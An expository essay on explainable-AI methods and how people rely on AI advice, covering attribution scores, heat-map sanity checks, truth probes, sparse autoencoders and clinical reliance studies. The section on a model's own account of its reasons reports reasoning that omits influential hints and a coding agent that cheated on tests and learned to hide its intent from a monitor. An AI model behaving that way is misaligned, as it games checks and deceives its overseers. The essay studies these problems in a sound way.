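Occlusion fails when either of two features would be enough to produce the output. Suppose a fire detector outputs 1 if it detects smoke or a humming lamp, and 0 otherwise. When both are present, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so both score 0, although together they caused the alarm.

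The Shapley value avoids this. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its members. For a model with *n* features, let *v*(*S*) be the output when the model receives only the features in the set *S* and baseline values for the rest. Add the features one at a time and note how much the output changes when feature *j* arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders:

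*φ*ⱼ = Σ [ |*S*|! · (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *j*, |*S*| is the number of features in it, and the factorials count the orders in which exactly those features come before *j*. In the fire detector, whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so smoke and hum get ½ each. In the scanner-tag classifier, the order makes no difference, and the tag gets 2.94 and the shadow 1.39, which add up to the log-odds. With 20 features there are about a million sets, so in practice software samples some of the orders.

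Some versions estimate a missing feature from the known ones instead of using its overall average. The tag and the shadow tend to occur together because both go with the disease, so each then gets some credit for the other, and the scores become 2.52 and 1.81. With these versions, the shadow would score about 0.8 even if the model ignored it completely. Both kinds of version are calculated correctly, but a reader would be wrong to take 0.8 to mean that the model uses the shadow.

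Two other methods are common for networks with many layers, and Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) describe both in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*. Integrated gradients moves the input gradually from the baseline to its real value and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and works backwards. Under the rule Delzer and Bender describe, each unit passes its relevance down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. When the process reaches the pixels, software can colour them by score to make a heat map. On the scanner-tag classifier, both methods give 2.94 and 1.39 again, because the model only adds up the contributions of its features. On deep networks, different methods can give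 different scores for the same image.

These scores are accurate, since the classifier relies on the tag about twice as heavily as on the shadow. A radiologist who sees a heat map highlight a printed tag will spot the fault at once. But someone who sees only "feature 1: 2.94, feature 2: 1.39" cannot tell which feature comes from the disease and which from the scanner. The scores are also identical at the second hospital, where the tag does not help predict disease. They describe the model, but whether the tag indicates disease depends on how the hospital uses its scanners.

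### Shortcuts that explanations have exposed

Explanation methods have worked best for shortcuts that a person can recognise on sight. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues used heat maps to show that an image classifier was identifying horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture.

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues applied this kind of investigation to models that learn without labels. The journal version is titled *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025). Many such models learn to place similar images close together in an internal space. Developers then build classifiers on top, so a shortcut in the underlying model can spread to all of them. Since these models have no predicted class to explain, the researchers explained the similarity score of two images by propagating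 it back to pairs of patches, one from each image.

They applied it to PubMedCLIP, a model adapted to medical images, on chest X-rays from the early pandemic. The model treated pairs of COVID-19 images as similar largely because both had writing on them. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP was 88.6% accurate overall, but it raised a false alarm on 10 of the 25 COVID-negative images that came from the same mixed collection as the positive ones. This 40% rate is imprecise because the sample is so small. The heat maps pointed to the cause without any information about where the images came from.

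CLIP, the general-purpose model from which PubMedCLIP derives, also relied on text. It matched two pictures of garbage trucks by the logo in the corner. When the researchers put a logo on every test image, CLIP's accuracy at classifying types of truck fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. They then removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text, and accuracy on the images with logos rose to 85.0%. Two other models relied mostly on the people holding the fish in pictures of fish. Their accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and from 83.1% to 75.6% on a rebalanced set of pictures that all included people.

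A simple system for spotting manufacturing defects scores each product photo by its distance from photos of good products. On the five product types where it worked well, its heat maps mostly covered the real defects but also some of the background. The researchers rewrote the explanation in terms of coarse and fine detail, without changing the model, and found that the scores on the background came from very fine detail. This would have been hard to discover from the heat maps alone, and it suggested that the system would perform worse without that detail. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the photos, which smooths away fine detail, the share of defects that the system missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the photos slightly before scoring them almost eliminated the increase.

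In these experiments, researchers used the explanation to predict what would break the model, and the prediction was correct. This is much better evidence than a plausible-looking heat map. Kauffmann and colleagues also argue that training methods cause such shortcuts more than the data do, because different models relied on different features. This claim is less certain because CLIP was trained on a different set of images.

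### Correcting a model through its explanations

Once an explanation reveals a shortcut, developers can try to train it away. Delzer and Bender compared five ways to do this on nine image datasets. In most of them, a shortcut predicted the correct class for 98% of the training images in one or both classes, and only eight training images of a given kind contradicted it. Before correction, a model for finding tumours in tissue was 99% accurate on held-out images with the same shortcut, but its accuracy averaged over all four combinations of class and shortcut was 55.3%.

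The method that did best, counterfactual knowledge distillation, uses a different type of explanation, one that changes an image as little as possible until the model changes its answer. If the model detects smiles by a watermark, the altered image may show the same unsmiling face with a bolder watermark. An expert labels this image "not smiling", and adding it to the training data makes the watermark less useful for predicting smiles.

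The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations for six of the nine datasets. The column headed "Without explanations" shows the better of two methods that use no explanations.

| Task | Shortcut | Before correction | Without explanations | With counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright or dark square | Background brightness | 51.1% | 61.3% | 94.5% |
| Smiling or not | Boldness of a watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 79.6% |
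| Blond or not | Sex | 72.7% | 73.1% | 79.1% |
| Tumour or healthy tissue | Hospital's colour cast | 55.3% | 72.6% | 78.7% |
| The same, with the link in one class only | Hospital's colour cast | 75.4% | 81.8% | 75.4% |
| Stage of an ovarian follicle | Size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 83.9% |

The counterfactual method performed best on six of the nine datasets, and another method based on explanations performed best on two more. However, the counterfactual method had an advantage because Delzer and Bender replaced the human expert with a second model trained on data without the shortcut. A developer who had such a model would have little need to repair the first. Bender also helped to invent the method. The researchers could not work out why it achieved nothing on the tumour images, because they lacked the expertise to say what a correct altered image should look like.

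Finding the shortcut was often harder than removing it. Several of the methods require knowing which images contain it, so Delzer and Bender tried to identify those images with Spectral Relevance Analysis, which Lapuschkin's group had developed. The technique makes heat maps for all the images and groups similar ones together, on the theory that each group reflects a different strategy of the model. Even though Delzer and Bender knew what they were looking for, they got usable groups for only five of the nine datasets. On one version of the smile task, the technique put 30 unsmiling faces in the group with a bold watermark, but only a fifth of them belonged there. On some tissue images, it instead picked out a black bar that appeared in only one class. The bar may have been an unplanned shortcut, in which case the technique found a real shortcut but not the one they were looking for.

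### Heat maps that ignore the model

A heat map can look convincing but have little to do with the model. Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) with two tests. The first replaces the model's trained weights with random ones. The second trains a new model on the same images with shuffled labels, so the model can only memorize individual examples. If the heat maps don't change a great deal in both cases, they cannot be explaining what the original model learned.

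Several popular methods failed. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM depended on neither the model's weights nor its training data. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the tested methods passed fully. For a handwritten zero, most methods produced much the same map whether the model had been trained on real labels or random ones. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which marks outlines without using a model, and its output resembled many of the heat maps. People presumably trusted the maps because an object's outline looks like something a good model would use.

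A later reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), weakens the verdict on individual methods by arguing that the results depend on the task. When a picture contains a single object, a map has only one place to highlight, whether or not the model is trained. The researchers built pictures with two objects and trained one model to name the first and another to name the second. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object for each model, and its maps differed visibly from the map of a random model. A method that fails the original test may therefore still work on other tasks. The test has become a routine minimum, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to its own new heat maps. Passing shows only that the map depends on the model, not that it describes the model correctly.

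### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In the successful cases, a person looked at the highlighted region and recognised it as irrelevant. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the user doesn't know which shortcut to look for. They planted shortcuts in image data, trained models that verifiably relied on them, and tried three types of explanation: attribution, scores for human concepts, and lists of the training examples that most influenced an answer. None was effective at revealing a shortcut the user did not already know about, especially one that isn't a visible object, such as a blurred background. Attribution also sometimes pointed to a shortcut in models that did not use it.

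The blur result makes sense because a heat map can only mark places. If a model relies on how sharp the whole background is, the map highlights the background, and a viewer will look there for an object. Kauffmann and colleagues avoided this problem by analyzing levels of detail instead of places, but they had to think of that alternative themselves.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a common measure of how well different kinds of explanation detect unknown shortcuts, and concludes that some may be effective. Schnake and colleagues have since changed what explanation scores refer to. They write each input as a weighted sum of a few dictionary entries, such as edges at various angles or standard shapes of a heartbeat trace, plus a remainder. The model receives the same input as before, so its answer does not change, but the scores now go to entries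 whose meaning somebody fixed in advance. A developer can also delete a shortcut's entry from the input, so that the model cannot use the same shortcut through another internal route. A shortcut that matches nothing in the dictionary would presumably be spread over several entries or left in the remainder, where it would be as hard to recognise as before.

### Different models with the same scores

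Better methods cannot remove every limit. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that models that behave very differently can receive the same score from any of a large family of methods. These methods, which include Shapley values and integrated gradients, are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. They are also linear, meaning that the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores.

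The simplest case has one feature. Suppose two fire detectors use only the room temperature, both output 0.6 at today's 20°C, and both have an average output of 0.3 across evenings. Completeness forces the score for temperature to be the difference, 0.3, in both. But if the room warms by a degree, the first detector's output may rise and the second's may fall, because they can differ at other temperatures and still have the same average. Using the score to predict the effect of one more degree is therefore no better than random guessing. The theorem extends this to many features.

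The result holds only for models flexible enough to behave one way near an input and another way elsewhere, as neural networks can. It doesn't affect the scanner-tag classifier, which is linear, so its score determines the weight. The result also concerns only conclusions drawn from the score. Someone who wants to know what another degree will do can change the input and run the model again, as in the robustness tests and the Othello experiments.

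*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scores for single features can misdescribe even very simple functions if the features are correlated. It also proves that scores for groups of features can succeed where scores for single features fail. Scoring groups fits the way people read heat maps, since they look at regions such as a shadow rather than single pixels, but a person or an algorithm still has to choose the groups.

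### Features inside language models

Scores for individual words explain little about how a language model reached a long answer, so much recent work looks for meaningful parts inside the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. Single neurons are poor choices for these parts because many respond to several unrelated things. This apparently happens because networks store more features than they have neurons, with each feature stored as a pattern across many neurons.

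A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to pull these patterns apart. It rewrites the internal state *h* as a sum of a few patterns *d*ᵢ from a long list, each with a strength *a*ᵢ. Training makes the following as small as possible:

‖*h* − Σ *a*ᵢ*d*ᵢ‖² + *λ* · Σ |*a*ᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the state, and the second penalises using many patterns at once. The setting *λ* balances the two. Anthropic's researchers found the Golden Gate Bridge feature in this way. The formula does not name the patterns, so a person or another language model reads the passages in which a pattern is strongest and suggests a name. That name is a guess about what the pattern represents, and the pattern's correlation with those passages is not enough to confirm it.

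The list of patterns also depends on the settings researchers choose. Williams and colleagues point out that a longer list can split one feature into several narrower ones, and that researchers have no agreed way to tell which version is right. They think it is a mistake to search for a single correct division, and that researchers should choose the one that best helps them predict and control the model. The record is mixed by that standard. In 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that classifiers built on autoencoder features did worse than ordinary probes at recognising harmful requests in unfamiliar data, and the team cut back its work on the technique.

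### What a truth probe detects

To use a probe, a researcher starts with a concept and looks for an internal state that corresponds to it. Several groups have trained probes to tell whether a language model "believes" a statement. They give the model true and false sentences and fit a classifier to its internal states. If this worked, it could serve as a lie detector for language models.

In 2023, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann tested such probes on negated statements, like "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had done well on statements like "Paris is the capital of France", but on the negated ones they often did little better than guessing, and sometimes did worse. A probe that tracked whether the model represented a statement as true should have done well on both kinds.

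A small calculation shows how a probe can be reliably wrong. Let *τ* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the model's internal state contains both *τ* and the product *τp*, and the probe computes

score = *aτ* + *bτp*

On plain statements *p* is 1, so the score is (*a* + *b*)*τ*, and any positive weights give perfect results. On negated statements the score is (*a* − *b*)*τ*, so a probe with *b* larger than *a* gets every one wrong. Training on plain statements cannot determine how the weight is divided between *a* and *b*, just as training on X-rays in which the tag and the shadow always appeared together could not determine how the weight was divided between those two. In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues reported finding roughly these two components in several language models, and a probe that separated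 them handled negation well.

Another kind of probe is trained without labels. It looks for any internal property that a statement and its negation never share, since they can't both be true. Levinstein and Herrmann object that many properties besides truth pass this test, such as being commonly believed. A probe for common belief would agree with a truth probe on almost every statement that researchers could check, but the two would disagree on popular misconceptions. Adding negated statements to the training data would not solve this problem.

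A probe is therefore also a detector. It has learned a regularity in the model's internal states, and researchers have to test whether that regularity tracks truth or something that usually accompanies it, using cases where the two differ. Sharkey and colleagues similarly note that probes find correlations, not causes. Levinstein and Herrmann do not conclude that language models lack beliefs. They think tracking the truth could well help a model predict text, and that whether models do so is an open empirical question.

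### A model's own account of its reasons

A language model can also explain its answers in words, but the explanation may not match how it computed them. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones and carrying the one. It had actually combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. Its description probably reflected the many human explanations of addition in its training data.

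When models reason at length before answering, their written reasoning can also leave out what influenced the answer. In another study from 2025, Anthropic's researchers added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may differ.

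Written reasoning can still be useful evidence. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that a second model caught a coding agent cheating on its tests far more often when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only the actions. When they trained the agent not to state plans to cheat, it learned to cheat without mentioning them. So an admission in the reasoning is worth taking seriously, but the lack of one proves little, especially if training has penalised admissions.

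### Flagging unusual processing without describing it

Because internal states are hard to name, some researchers try to work without naming them. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, proposed mechanistic anomaly detection. This method would record what happens inside a model on a set of trusted cases, then flag any case where the model produces a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason.

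Take a fire monitor that outputs "no fire". On trusted evenings, one of its internal states follows the few particles that are always in the air. It averages 10, with a standard deviation of 2. One evening somebody tapes over the sensor. The output is still "no fire", but the internal state is 0, which is five standard deviations from its average. A check on the output would notice nothing. With many internal states, a simple version adds up the squared deviations:

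*D*² = Σ ((*h*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ)²

where *h*ᵢ is the current value of state *i*, and *μ*ᵢ and *σ*ᵢ are its mean and standard deviation on the trusted cases. (A fuller version allows for states that vary together.) The flag goes up when *D*² passes a threshold.

This method is attractive because nobody has to know in advance what can go wrong or understand what any internal state represents. But the flag doesn't describe what caused it. A new air filter might lower the same state as much as the tape does, so a person has to go and look. If a monitor relied on a humming lamp throughout the trusted cases, the method would also treat that reliance as normal in later cases. The defect-spotting system that Kauffmann and colleagues studied measured distance from normal examples in much the same way. It had learned to count irrelevant fine detail as part of that distance, which nobody noticed until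 the researchers explained its scores.

### Opacity or a missing link

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in a 2022 paper that our understanding of the world through a model is usually limited less by the model's opacity than by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about. She compares a network that classifies skin lesions with one meant to identify people's sexual orientation from photographs. The two may be equally opaque, but medicine has long established that a lesion's appearance is related to cancer, while little evidence links faces to sexual orientation. The lesion network can therefore add to what doctors understand, while the other adds little to our understanding of orientation. Sullivan grants that we still need a broad idea of how a model works.

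The scanner-tag classifier supports her view. It consists of two numbers that anyone can read, so it is not opaque, but a reader who has never heard of the tag learns nothing from it about the disease. Talking to the staff who assign patients to scanners would help.

Her skin example shows why opacity still matters. In 2019, Julia Winkler and colleagues found that a network for detecting melanoma gave higher risk scores to harmless moles when a surgeon had marked the skin beside them with ink. Dermatological evidence links a lesion's appearance to cancer, but there is no such evidence for ink, and nobody can tell whether a network depends on the lesion or the ink without looking inside the network or testing it. Explanation methods can show which link needs evidence, as they did when they showed PubMedCLIP matching X-rays by the writing on them, but they cannot supply that evidence.

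That assumes the explanation is true of the model, and the philosopher Andrés Páez doubts that many are. A common way to explain a network is to fit a simpler model to its outputs and show people the simpler model. Philosophers usually require an explanation to be factive, meaning that it must be true. Páez argued in 2019 that this requirement can't be met for many machine learning models, because a description that people can follow will leave out or distort much of what the model does. He would drop the requirement and ask instead whether the explanation helps particular people use the model and draw correct conclusions about it.

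A surrogate for the scanner-tag classifier could be the rule "disease if the tag is present". The rule agrees with the classifier's diagnosis for every patient, but it is a false description of how the classifier works, because the classifier also uses the shadow. A hospital manager deciding whether to buy the system would still learn from the rule that the diagnoses follow the tag, which is the most important fact about the system. A doctor who wanted to know why the system is 99% confident about one patient and 83% confident about another would be misled, because that difference comes entirely from the shadow.

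## How people rely on a system's advice and explanations

Experiments can measure whether explanations help people in the way Páez asks. In a typical experiment, people decide a series of cases with advice from an AI system, and some participants also see explanations. The researchers know the right answers, so they can count how often people follow the advice when it is right and when it is wrong.

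People rely on advice appropriately if they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, uses this definition. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, so a nurse may distrust a monitor and still follow it because she has no time to check.

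### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose three doctors each diagnose the same 100 patients with advice from a classifier that diagnoses 80 of them correctly. Each patient either has the disease or doesn't, so a doctor who overrides wrong advice gets the right answer.

| Doctor | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Decisions that agree with the advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
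| Anna | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80 | 68 |
| Ben | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Clara | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 | 92 |

Anna and Clara each agree with the classifier 80% of the time. Anna agrees at that rate whether it is right or wrong, while Clara rejects most of its mistakes. Ben always agrees with it. He makes more errors than Clara but fewer than Anna, although neither he nor Anna can tell good advice from bad.

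Let *p* be the share of advice that is right, *c* the share of right advice that a doctor follows, and *w* the share of wrong advice that the doctor follows. Then

share of correct decisions = *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·(1 − *w*)

Raising both *c* and *w* by one percentage point changes the share of correct decisions by 2*p* − 1 points, which is 0.6 points here. So if the advice is right more than half the time, people can become more accurate just by agreeing more. The difference *c* − *w* better measures whether they can spot mistakes. It is zero for Anna and Ben and 75 points for Clara.

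This matters most when conditions change. At a hospital where the classifier is right about only half the patients, Ben's accuracy falls to 50%, while Clara's falls only to about 88% if she still recognises its mistakes as well as before.

### Results across many experiments

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone and the two together performed. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations. In more than 95% of the combinations, the AI system gave its input and a person made the final decision.

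When people outperformed the AI system, the combination of the two beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI system outperformed people, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion. They point to an earlier study in which the AI system was 73% accurate at two tasks. People classified 81% of bird pictures correctly on their own and 90% with advice. With fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time on their own, which is little better than guessing, and 69% with advice, which is still four points below the AI system.

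An organisation can choose whichever of the person and the AI system performs better alone only if it knows in advance which one that is. Held-out tests can give the wrong answer, as they did for the scanner-tag classifier. The experiments also predate current AI systems. If newer systems outperform people at more tasks, the combination may do worse than the AI system alone more often.

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between systems that gave explanations and those that didn't. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues say they think this is because most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers that reported the experiments and found that the typical study had a single session of about 30 cases and no outcome feedback, meaning that participants weren't told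 the right answer after each case.

When people received explanations without feedback, they and the system together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30. This makes sense, because an explanation shows features of a case that a person could learn to associate with the system's mistakes, but only if the person finds out which answers were mistakes. The evidence for a benefit is weak, because it rests on 24 results and the interval around the estimate runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No study in the collection compared feedback with no feedback experimentally, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues adjusted for several such differences, one at a time, and saw the same pattern.

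Feedback is also hard to get where people use safety monitors. If chemical plant operators open a cooling valve whenever the monitor warns them, they never learn which warnings were false. A doctor who treats a patient early has the same problem.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined studies with 7,706 participants to measure what explanations add to AI advice alone. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. This may be an overestimate, because the gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05 in those with a low risk, too small to distinguish from zero. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether people saw scores for features, similar examples, or changes that would have altered the system's answer.

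Specialists may not benefit more from explanations than other people do. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own and 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding heat maps raised their accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

### A biased model with revealing heat maps

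Average results show little about the case that matters most for safety, in which a model relies on a shortcut and its explanation reveals it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this case with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

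Each clinician assessed two patients without AI and six with a model's predictions. Three of those six patients had predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and the other three had predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. That model's heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, so anyone who understood them could have seen that something was wrong.

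Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The heat maps may have had no effect, or they may have recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. Either way, these clinicians were still clearly less accurate than they had been without AI.

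According to MDedge, a medical news site, the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness might explain part of the drop from the baseline, but it is unlikely to explain why the clinicians did about 14 points worse with the biased model than with the accurate one. The clinicians also had no patient to examine. In a real hospital they might have caught more of the model's mistakes, or fewer if they were in a hurry.

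An explanation can accurately show what a model relied on and still not change what people do. The clinicians in this study were not radiologists, and highlighted bones are less obviously wrong than a highlighted scanner tag. They had to know that the colours marked what the model relied on and that evidence of pneumonia should be in the lungs, and then connect the two while diagnosing a patient.

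### Advice about used cars

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged whether asking prices were reasonable. Each saw 16 listings with photographs, technical details and advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Three car experts had set the right answers. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time.

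They divided the participants into four groups of 60. One group saw only the model's overall verdict. A second group also saw two partial verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the technical details. The other two groups saw the same verdicts as the first two, along with short written explanations.

| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Correct decisions |
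|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Overall and partial verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| All verdicts, explained | 77% | 35% | 67% |

Across the groups combined, explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of decisions that were correct rose by about three percentage points. The standard deviation in this experiment was 11.5 points, so Haag's average gain of 0.09 standard deviations would be about one point.

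Mishra and colleagues warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, even though explanations seem to have helped people accept good advice and done no harm with bad advice. Each person saw only about four listings with wrong advice, so the study could have missed a real fall or rise of several points in how often people overrode it. The full table suggests instead that people agreed with the advice more in general. The difference between the shares of right and wrong advice that people followed, *c* − *w*, was about 12 points in the group that saw least and 13 in the group that saw most.

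The partial verdicts had a clearer drawback. With them, people followed more of the right advice (74.7%, up from 69.8%) but overrode less of the wrong advice (35.8%, down from 41.9%). The effect came from listings where the photographs and the technical details led to the same verdict. People took this agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had set the advice to be right 75% of the time whether or not the partial verdicts agreed. When the partial verdicts conflicted, seeing them did not change what people did.

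The participants acted reasonably, since two assessments based on different evidence are often more reliable when they agree. Nobody could have guessed that this was no longer true for the selected listings. Outside an experiment, a humming lamp could similarly affect two sensors so that their readings agreed on a fire monitor, and a guard might mistake this for independent confirmation.

All four groups did worse than the model alone, which was right 75% of the time. Across the experiment, people overrode right advice in 20.8% of their decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%. They would have scored higher by following all the advice, even without knowing when the model was wrong.

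### Why people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's advice and neglect information that contradicts it. It can lead people to miss an event because the system didn't report it, or to follow the system's recommendation despite good evidence against it. Linda Skitka and colleagues observed both errors in a simulated flight task in 1999. Participants with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid monitored their instruments less well than those with no aid.

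Explanations can strengthen this bias because people treat them as signs of competence. *AI‑augmented decision‑making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the mere presence of an explanation increased trust. A fluent reason for calling a car overpriced sounds knowledgeable, and a heat map looks technical, whether or not the answer is right. Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can also be easy to read and persuasive while misdescribing how the model reached its answer.

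Checking an explanation also takes effort, often as much as doing the task. Suppose a model predicts pneumonia and a heat map highlights part of a lung. To find out whether that part shows pneumonia, the doctor has to read the X-ray, which is the task the model was supposed to help with. If the model is usually right, accepting its answer saves time and rarely causes trouble. Mishra and colleagues report earlier research in which people's ability to verify a claim themselves predicted their reliance better than whether they had an explanation.

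People pay less attention when there is little to find. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if an AI system rarely makes errors, and then miss the few it does make. Rare targets are easier to miss even when no AI is involved. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for tools. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did, partly because they gave up searching sooner. Someone who checks a system that is wrong in 1% of cases is in a similar position, and would be right 99% of the time by approving everything.

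When a safety monitor improves and makes fewer errors, the people in charge get less practice at catching them and have less reason to look. They may still be better off overall, because there are fewer errors to catch, but each remaining error is more likely to get past them.

People can also lose the skills they need to check a system's advice. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors find growths called adenomas. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients before the introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. One would expect this drop if the doctors had come to depend on the system, but the study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of it.

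A loss of skill would be hard to notice while the system works, because the system makes up for what the doctors no longer see. It would show when the system failed or was used on a kind of patient it handled badly. In the results Vaccaro and colleagues collected, adding a person to an AI system improves on the system alone mainly where the person is better at the task. If using the system erodes that advantage, a combination that works well at first could get worse.

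### Remedies for over-reliance

One remedy is to have people decide for themselves before they see the advice. Kokje and colleagues tried versions of this in three experiments. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with advice from a face recognition system that was right 92.5% of the time. In some conditions, they saw the system's advice or its similarity rating for the faces only if they asked for it. In another, they decided first and saw the system's answer only if it differed from theirs.

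None of these arrangements significantly changed how many pairs people judged correctly. People who asked for advice followed it more than people who received it automatically, perhaps because they asked when they were unsure. People who had already made a decision were less likely to follow advice that contradicted it, so they rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice.

The formula for the three doctors shows why that trade is hard to justify when advice is usually right. If advice is right 92.5% of the time, there are about 12 pieces of right advice for each wrong one, so people who reject an extra 1% of the right advice have to catch an extra 12% of the wrong advice to make up for it. Deciding first is therefore more promising when a system is often wrong, or when accepting wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice.

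A related approach, called cognitive forcing, interrupts people's quick acceptance of advice, for instance by making them wait for it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that it reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing explanations, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. In a busy workplace, people would probably find ways around such designs.

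Explanations that make an answer easy to check may avoid some of this resistance. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in 2023 by asking people to find the way out of mazes with help from a simulated AI system. An explanation that let people quickly check the suggested route reduced over-reliance in hard mazes but made little difference in easy ones, where people could check the answer without help. The researchers concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and that many earlier explanations had not reduced the effort enough.

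A maze is a favourable case because following a route is much easier than finding one. Some warnings could be similarly easy to check. If a fire monitor sends a guard a list of particle densities, he has to interpret them or walk to the kitchen. A live picture of the kitchen would let him see at once whether someone is making toast. The picture would not explain how the monitor reached its score, but it would help the guard judge what the score means. Many medical predictions cannot be checked this way, since nobody can look at a picture and see whether a patient will get worse tomorrow.

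Mishra and colleagues propose that displays like theirs show partial verdicts only when they conflict, show what the conflict means for the system's reliability, and explain the conflict instead of giving arguments for each side. They did not test these changes, but their results give a reason to try them, since agreement among the verdicts made people less critical.

Feedback might help people learn when to override advice, as Berger and colleagues argue, but it can also make them less careful. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier face-matching experiment in which participants learned after each pair whether they had been right. After repeated good experiences with the system's advice, participants relied on it more. Relying on it more is reasonable if the system stays equally reliable, but it would leave them badly prepared for a distribution shift.

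Airports give screeners feedback on rare events by using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and then tells the screeners whether they noticed them. A hospital could similarly add old cases with known errors to a training session, so that doctors see errors more often and get prompt feedback. But someone would already have found these errors, so practising on them might do little to prepare doctors for a new shortcut.

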